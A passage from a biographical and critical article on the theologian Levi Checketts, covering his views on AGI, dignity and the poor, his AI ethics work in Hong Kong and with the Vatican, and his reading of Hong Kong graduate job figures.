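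In 2024 he told AI and Faith that he did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across the full range of intellectual tasks. He said that human intelligence includes beauty, morality, care, wonder and wisdom, which nobody can quantify. He thought people would at best build something that others treat as an intelligent human, and that chatbots already fit this description.

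By late 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics and could often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. The mathematics alone does not contradict Checketts, who had already named mathematics and data analysis as things AI does well. He thought AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was a more important achievement than a computer's victory at the board game Go. The range of things the systems can now do is harder to reconcile with his doubt about AGI. His reason for that doubt was also weak from the start, since a language model can learn from examples to judge a poem or give moral advice, without anyone first reducing beauty or goodness to a formula. He can still say that the machine does not understand what it is doing, but then no test of ability could show that a system is AGI, and his doubt no longer predicts what AI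 will be able to do.

None of this weakens the claim about dignity. If AI becomes better than most people at most intellectual work, ranking people by intelligence becomes more dangerous, and for many more people than the poor. But the 2022 article's advice to call AI "calculating machinery" and not intelligence gets harder to follow as the machinery improves. Checketts would be safer denying that dignity depends on intelligence at all, an option he mentioned in 2022 but did not develop much. He moves towards it in Living Lutheran, where he points out that the Bible never makes intelligence a condition of dignity.

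His view on whether an AI could be a person follows from the same concern. In 2022 he argued that an AI would lack human dignity unless it could recognise that its interests conflicted with those of its programmers. In 2024 he was more open, and agreed in part with philosophers who want people to extend moral concern to animals, the earth and even AI. He still thought that Christianity would probably never fully accept an AI as a person, and Catholicism least of all, because of the importance it gives to mortal bodies. He also raised practical questions, such as how a court could punish something that cannot lose years of its life in prison.

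Checketts worries most that people have only so much concern to give. It is easier to be kind to a machine designed to please than to a difficult person, and campaigners might win rights for AI that the poor do not yet enjoy in practice. It is uncertain whether concern is limited in this way. Checketts himself takes hope from the fact that many societies have come to recognise the rights of women, ethnic minorities and, increasingly, animals. Those movements did not generally succeed by taking concern away from one another.

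## Work in Hong Kong and with the Vatican

Checketts published *Poor Technology* as a professor in Hong Kong, where he works on AI with Asian philosophers and theologians and with the Vatican. It is not clear exactly when he moved there. The earliest dated record of him in the job is a conference programme from Hong Kong Baptist University (2023), for an event that began on 30 March 2023, but he had probably arrived well before then. After the move he set up an Asian research group with a Vatican office, and in October 2024 he wrote of three years of conversations with that office, which suggests he moved in about 2021.

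In March 2023 Checketts was a research fellow at Hong Kong Baptist University's Centre for Applied Ethics. By October 2024 he had become its associate director. The philosopher Benedict Chan is the director. The centre opened in May 1992, and the university describes it as the first of its kind in China. Its researchers built its reputation in bioethics and in just war theory, which concerns when and how a country may fight. They are now turning to AI, sustainable development, peace, and animal and environmental ethics.

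Hong Kong Baptist University has also advertised for a doctoral student to study how AI affects vulnerable people in Hong Kong, including the elderly, the poor, primary school pupils and sex workers. The student would receive HK$18,930 a month for two years, and the work includes empirical research. Such a project could test Checketts's 2022 prediction that AI would lower people's opinion of the poor, for example by asking welfare claimants whether officials treat them differently once software is involved.

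### The Vatican's research groups

Checketts was still in California when he joined the Vatican's work on AI in March 2020, through a joint committee of the Pontifical Council for Culture and Santa Clara University. Pope Francis merged the council into the new Dicastery for Culture and Education in 2022. The committee was apparently the starting point for an AI research group of North American scholars at the dicastery's Centre for Digital Culture, which Bishop Paul Tighe founded. In December 2023 the group published its first book, *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (Gaudet, Herzfeld and colleagues, 2023). The American Catholic magazine Commonweal describes it as a guide for Catholics and others discussing the ethical uses of AI.

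Checketts is not one of the book's authors, but Gaudet's co-authors include Brian Green of Santa Clara University, who had co-edited the volume on religious transhumanism in which Checketts wrote about the steersman.

The North American group was also concerned about the poor, but for a different reason. Daniels (2026), in *What A.I. has to do with poverty and human dignity*, describes its discussion of software that scores prisoners up for parole. The software was more than twice as likely to give Black people a false high-risk score. The group concluded that indiscriminate use of AI in political and legal decisions puts unfair burdens on the poor. Better software or stricter rules could reduce that harm. Checketts worries more about what people will count as intelligence, which even a perfectly accurate parole system would not change.

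### The 2023 conference

The three-day conference that opened on 30 March 2023 had 27 papers. Checketts chaired the opening ceremony and gave closing remarks with Chan and the head of their department. Speakers came from Hong Kong, Macau, mainland China, Japan, South Korea, Thailand, the Philippines, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. The two keynote speakers were Carl Mitcham, with whom Checketts revived *Theology and Technology*, and the journalist Karen Hao, who asked whether AI was on course to "benefit all of humanity", as OpenAI promises in its mission statement.

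Several speakers doubted that one set of ethical principles could suit every country. Soraj Hongladarom, a philosopher at Chulalongkorn University in Thailand, proposed starting with the norms that a society already accepts because they lead to good results. Pak-Hang Wong, who then worked for the online retailer Zalando and has since joined the Hong Kong centre, reinterpreted "trustworthy AI" using Confucian ideas of trust and sincerity. Robert Boyles of De La Salle University in Manila considered how the Philippines might respond to the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a statement from a Vatican conference. He judged the government poorly prepared because of its record on ethics, education and rights.

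Hongladarom's proposal would be difficult for Checketts, since a society's accepted norms can include contempt for the poor. The American theologian Philip Butler, whose work was closer to Checketts's concerns, argued that language models favour white American English. He described a growing dataset drawn from Black literature that would let a model work in Black vernacular English. This is a practical version of what Checketts calls "poor AI", though for a group defined by race and culture rather than poverty.

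### Language models and the *Zhuangzi*

Checketts gave a paper called "Xerox and Jixin" on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. He begins with the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room", in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. The replies are fluent, but the person understands none of them. Checketts thinks language models give a similar illusion of thought.

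He then turns to the German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who called modern society "one-dimensional" because it accepts a single way of thinking and shuts out alternatives. Checketts argues that language models do this too, because they rest on one idea of what knowledge is and impose it on their users.

His answer comes from the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Daoist classic. In one of its stories, Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, meets an old man who carries water from a well to his garden in a jar. Zigong tells him about a lever that could water a hundred plots in a day. The gardener already knows about it but would be ashamed to use it. He says that people who rely on machines develop a *jixin*, a machine-like or "scheming" mind, which leaves them unsettled and unable to live by the Dao, the natural way of things. Checketts advises people to be cautious about artificial minds and to look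 for new thoughts through philosophical argument, poetry or the Dao.

The story suits Checketts's wider argument because a labourer corrects Zigong, who is known in Chinese tradition as a rich merchant. But the gardener objects even to a lever, and his reasoning, taken strictly, would rule out nearly every machine. That conflicts with Checketts's steersman, which he had designed to avoid refusing all change.

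Checketts's complaint about a single way of thinking is easier to defend because researchers can test it. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported that writers who took ideas from a chatbot wrote stories that readers rated more highly but that were more alike. This finding supports his fear that language models narrow thought, but it does not show whether the narrower style belongs to any one social class.

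Checketts and Chan collected work from the conference in a book, *Social and Ethical Considerations of AI in East Asia and Beyond* (2025). According to the bookseller Schweitzer Online, Checketts's chapter has a new subtitle, "On Metonymy and Large Language Models". Metonymy means calling something by the name of a related thing, as when people call any photocopy a Xerox. Checketts complained in 2022 that people use the word "intelligence" for calculation, and the subtitle suggests that he still sees word choice as a large part of the problem.

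In their *Introduction* (2025), Checketts and Chan list art, sex robots, threats to human existence and "ghost workers" among the book's subjects. Ghost workers label data and check answers for AI companies, usually out of public view. Daniels reports that those in Kenya, India, the Philippines and Venezuela earn less than $2 an hour. Poor people in Asia are therefore already helping to build AI, but they lack the influence over it that Checketts wants them to have.

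He also returned to Teilhard de Chardin, who spent much of his career in China. Checketts gave a paper at another of the university's conferences, in June 2023, about a time in 1923 when Teilhard was in the Ordos Desert of Inner Mongolia and had no bread or wine for Mass. Teilhard offered up the world around him instead, in a prayer that combines religious language with evolution and atomic theory. According to the programme from Hong Kong Baptist University (2023), Checketts sees the prayer as a model for bringing science into worship without distorting the science or making God less mysterious.

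### Whether Asia should speak with one voice

The Vatican co-organised the next AI conference, on 16 and 17 October 2024. Checketts organised it for the university and Angel Gonzalez-Ferrer for the Centre for Digital Culture. According to Hong Kong Baptist University's *CAE AI Conference 2024* (2024), the conference had 21 speakers and aimed to bring Asian perspectives into a discussion to which North Americans had already contributed a book.

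Checketts reported on the event in *Global scholars gather in Hong Kong to discuss ethics of AI*, an article for the Sunday Examiner, a Catholic newspaper in Hong Kong. He writes that more than a hundred people attended. The speakers came from the same places as in 2023, except New Zealand, and also from Taiwan, Vietnam and India. They discussed Confucian ethics, whether different religions could regard an AI as a person, human rights, how to train values into AI, war and the environment. Poverty is not on his list, though he says there were too many issues to cover. The organisers left long periods for discussion, but by the second day they often had to cut it short.

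The participants disagreed about what should come next. The Centre for Digital Culture hoped to promote Asian voices, and many participants liked the idea of a joint response but worried that it would treat Asia as a single culture. Checketts thought Asia's diversity could be a strength because the social problems around AI are so complex. He appealed to subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that people closest to a problem should deal with it where they can, and expected the right answers for China or the Philippines to differ from those for Silicon Valley.

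A joint statement would be easier for Vatican officials to use than 21 separate papers, but somebody would have to decide what counts as the Asian view. Checketts faces the same problem when he writes about the perspective of the poor. A book in which each chapter presents the view of one country or tradition would avoid this problem. The 2025 volume is close to that, but it came from the 2023 conference, not the Vatican project. Gonzalez-Ferrer asked the participants to continue their conversation for another one to two years, until October 2026 at the latest. By mid-2026 the group did not appear to have published an Asian counterpart to *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*.

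Checketts is also co-editor in chief of *Techné*, a leading journal in the philosophy of technology. He has been a fellow of AI and Faith since August 2021, and a biography on the bookseller Alibris's site lists him as a member of the advisory board of AI Theology, an online project. He is president of the Notre Dame Club of Hong Kong, according to U.S. Catholic.

### Pope Leo's encyclical in Hong Kong

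On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal teaching letter) on protecting the human person in the age of AI. According to America, Leo chose his name in reference to Leo XIII, whose *Rerum novarum* dealt with the effects of the industrial revolution. In June, Checketts applied the encyclical to Hong Kong in a Sunday Examiner article, *Magnifica Humanitas on education, the economy and labour*. He writes that the city seems to have gone "all in" on AI. It has more than 300 AI companies, and mainland Chinese AI firms often go public there.

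Checketts starts with schools, where the government is adding AI to the secondary curriculum. He accepts that AI helps pupils with science and mathematics. In the humanities, he says, students use it to summarise the reading, find ideas and write their essays, so they miss the slow work that would teach them to think. Leo therefore asks for restraint. But many Hong Kong families pay for private tutors, and a good AI tutor could help a child whose parents cannot afford one. Checketts does not consider this, although his own test for a technology is whether the poor clearly benefit.

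On finance, Checketts uses Leo's point that the world has become richer while fewer people hold more of the wealth. Leo thinks finance should help create and develop work. He believes redistribution afterwards is not enough, because justice applies at every stage from raising money to selling the product. Checketts asks people in finance and government to plan carefully and act responsibly, but he does not say which investments they should refuse.

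He warns that some workers will lose their jobs and others will keep jobs in which software tracks them. Leo says that even people whose basic needs are met suffer if they have nothing to do. Checketts is more cautious here than in his earlier essay on Teilhard. He says that automation will leave many people behind unless they have strong social support, and that work must be both dignified and available to all. He supports Leo's call for companies and governments to provide continuous training and to count the quality of work as a measure of success.

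As evidence for the first danger, he says automation has cut the jobs available to Hong Kong's graduates from 80,000 in 2022 to 31,000 "today". He cites the South China Morning Post of 16 May, probably Jiang's *‘Too hard’: is AI squeezing graduates out of Hong Kong’s job market?*, which reports a 61 per cent fall in vacancies and quotes a student who blames AI. The numbers come from the Hong Kong government's *LCQ4* of 13 May 2026, a minister's answer to a lawmaker. They are correct, but the lower one is the total for 2025, and both count only full-time vacancies on a jobs website that the city's eight public universities run.

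Macao News and Yiu, a South China Morning Post reporter, give figures for the other years:

| Year | Full-time graduate vacancies on the universities' website |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 63,543 |
| 2022 | About 80,000 |
| 2023 | More than 87,600 |
| 2024 | 68,728 |
| 2025 | 30,798 |

Vacancies rose in the year after ChatGPT appeared, and more than three-quarters of the fall since 2022 came in 2025. The decline continued in 2026, but more slowly. RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reports 6,800 vacancies in the first quarter of 2026, 14 per cent fewer than a year earlier.

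AI is probably part of the explanation. The Hong Kong government says it has begun to affect demand for entry-level staff, and the falls were especially steep in administration, at nearly 90 per cent, and in programming and other IT work, at nearly 80 per cent. But a recruitment consultant cited by Yiu also blames the uncertain economy, and employers may have moved their advertisements elsewhere. The number of graduates under 30 in work hardly changed, from about 270,000 in 2024 to 268,000 in 2025. Newcomers could still face a serious problem if those who already have jobs are keeping them. Checketts is right to be concerned, but he goes beyond the evidence when he attributes the whole fall to automation.

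The figures also do not fit his earlier work well. In 2022 he expected AI to raise the standing of people who think like its designers, yet programmers are now among the first to find fewer openings. Graduates are also not usually the poorest people in a city, and the vacancy count does not cover cleaners or delivery drivers. The graduates with the most to lose come from poor families, as Checketts did. They may have relied on a degree to escape poverty, and their parents cannot support them through a long search for a first job.
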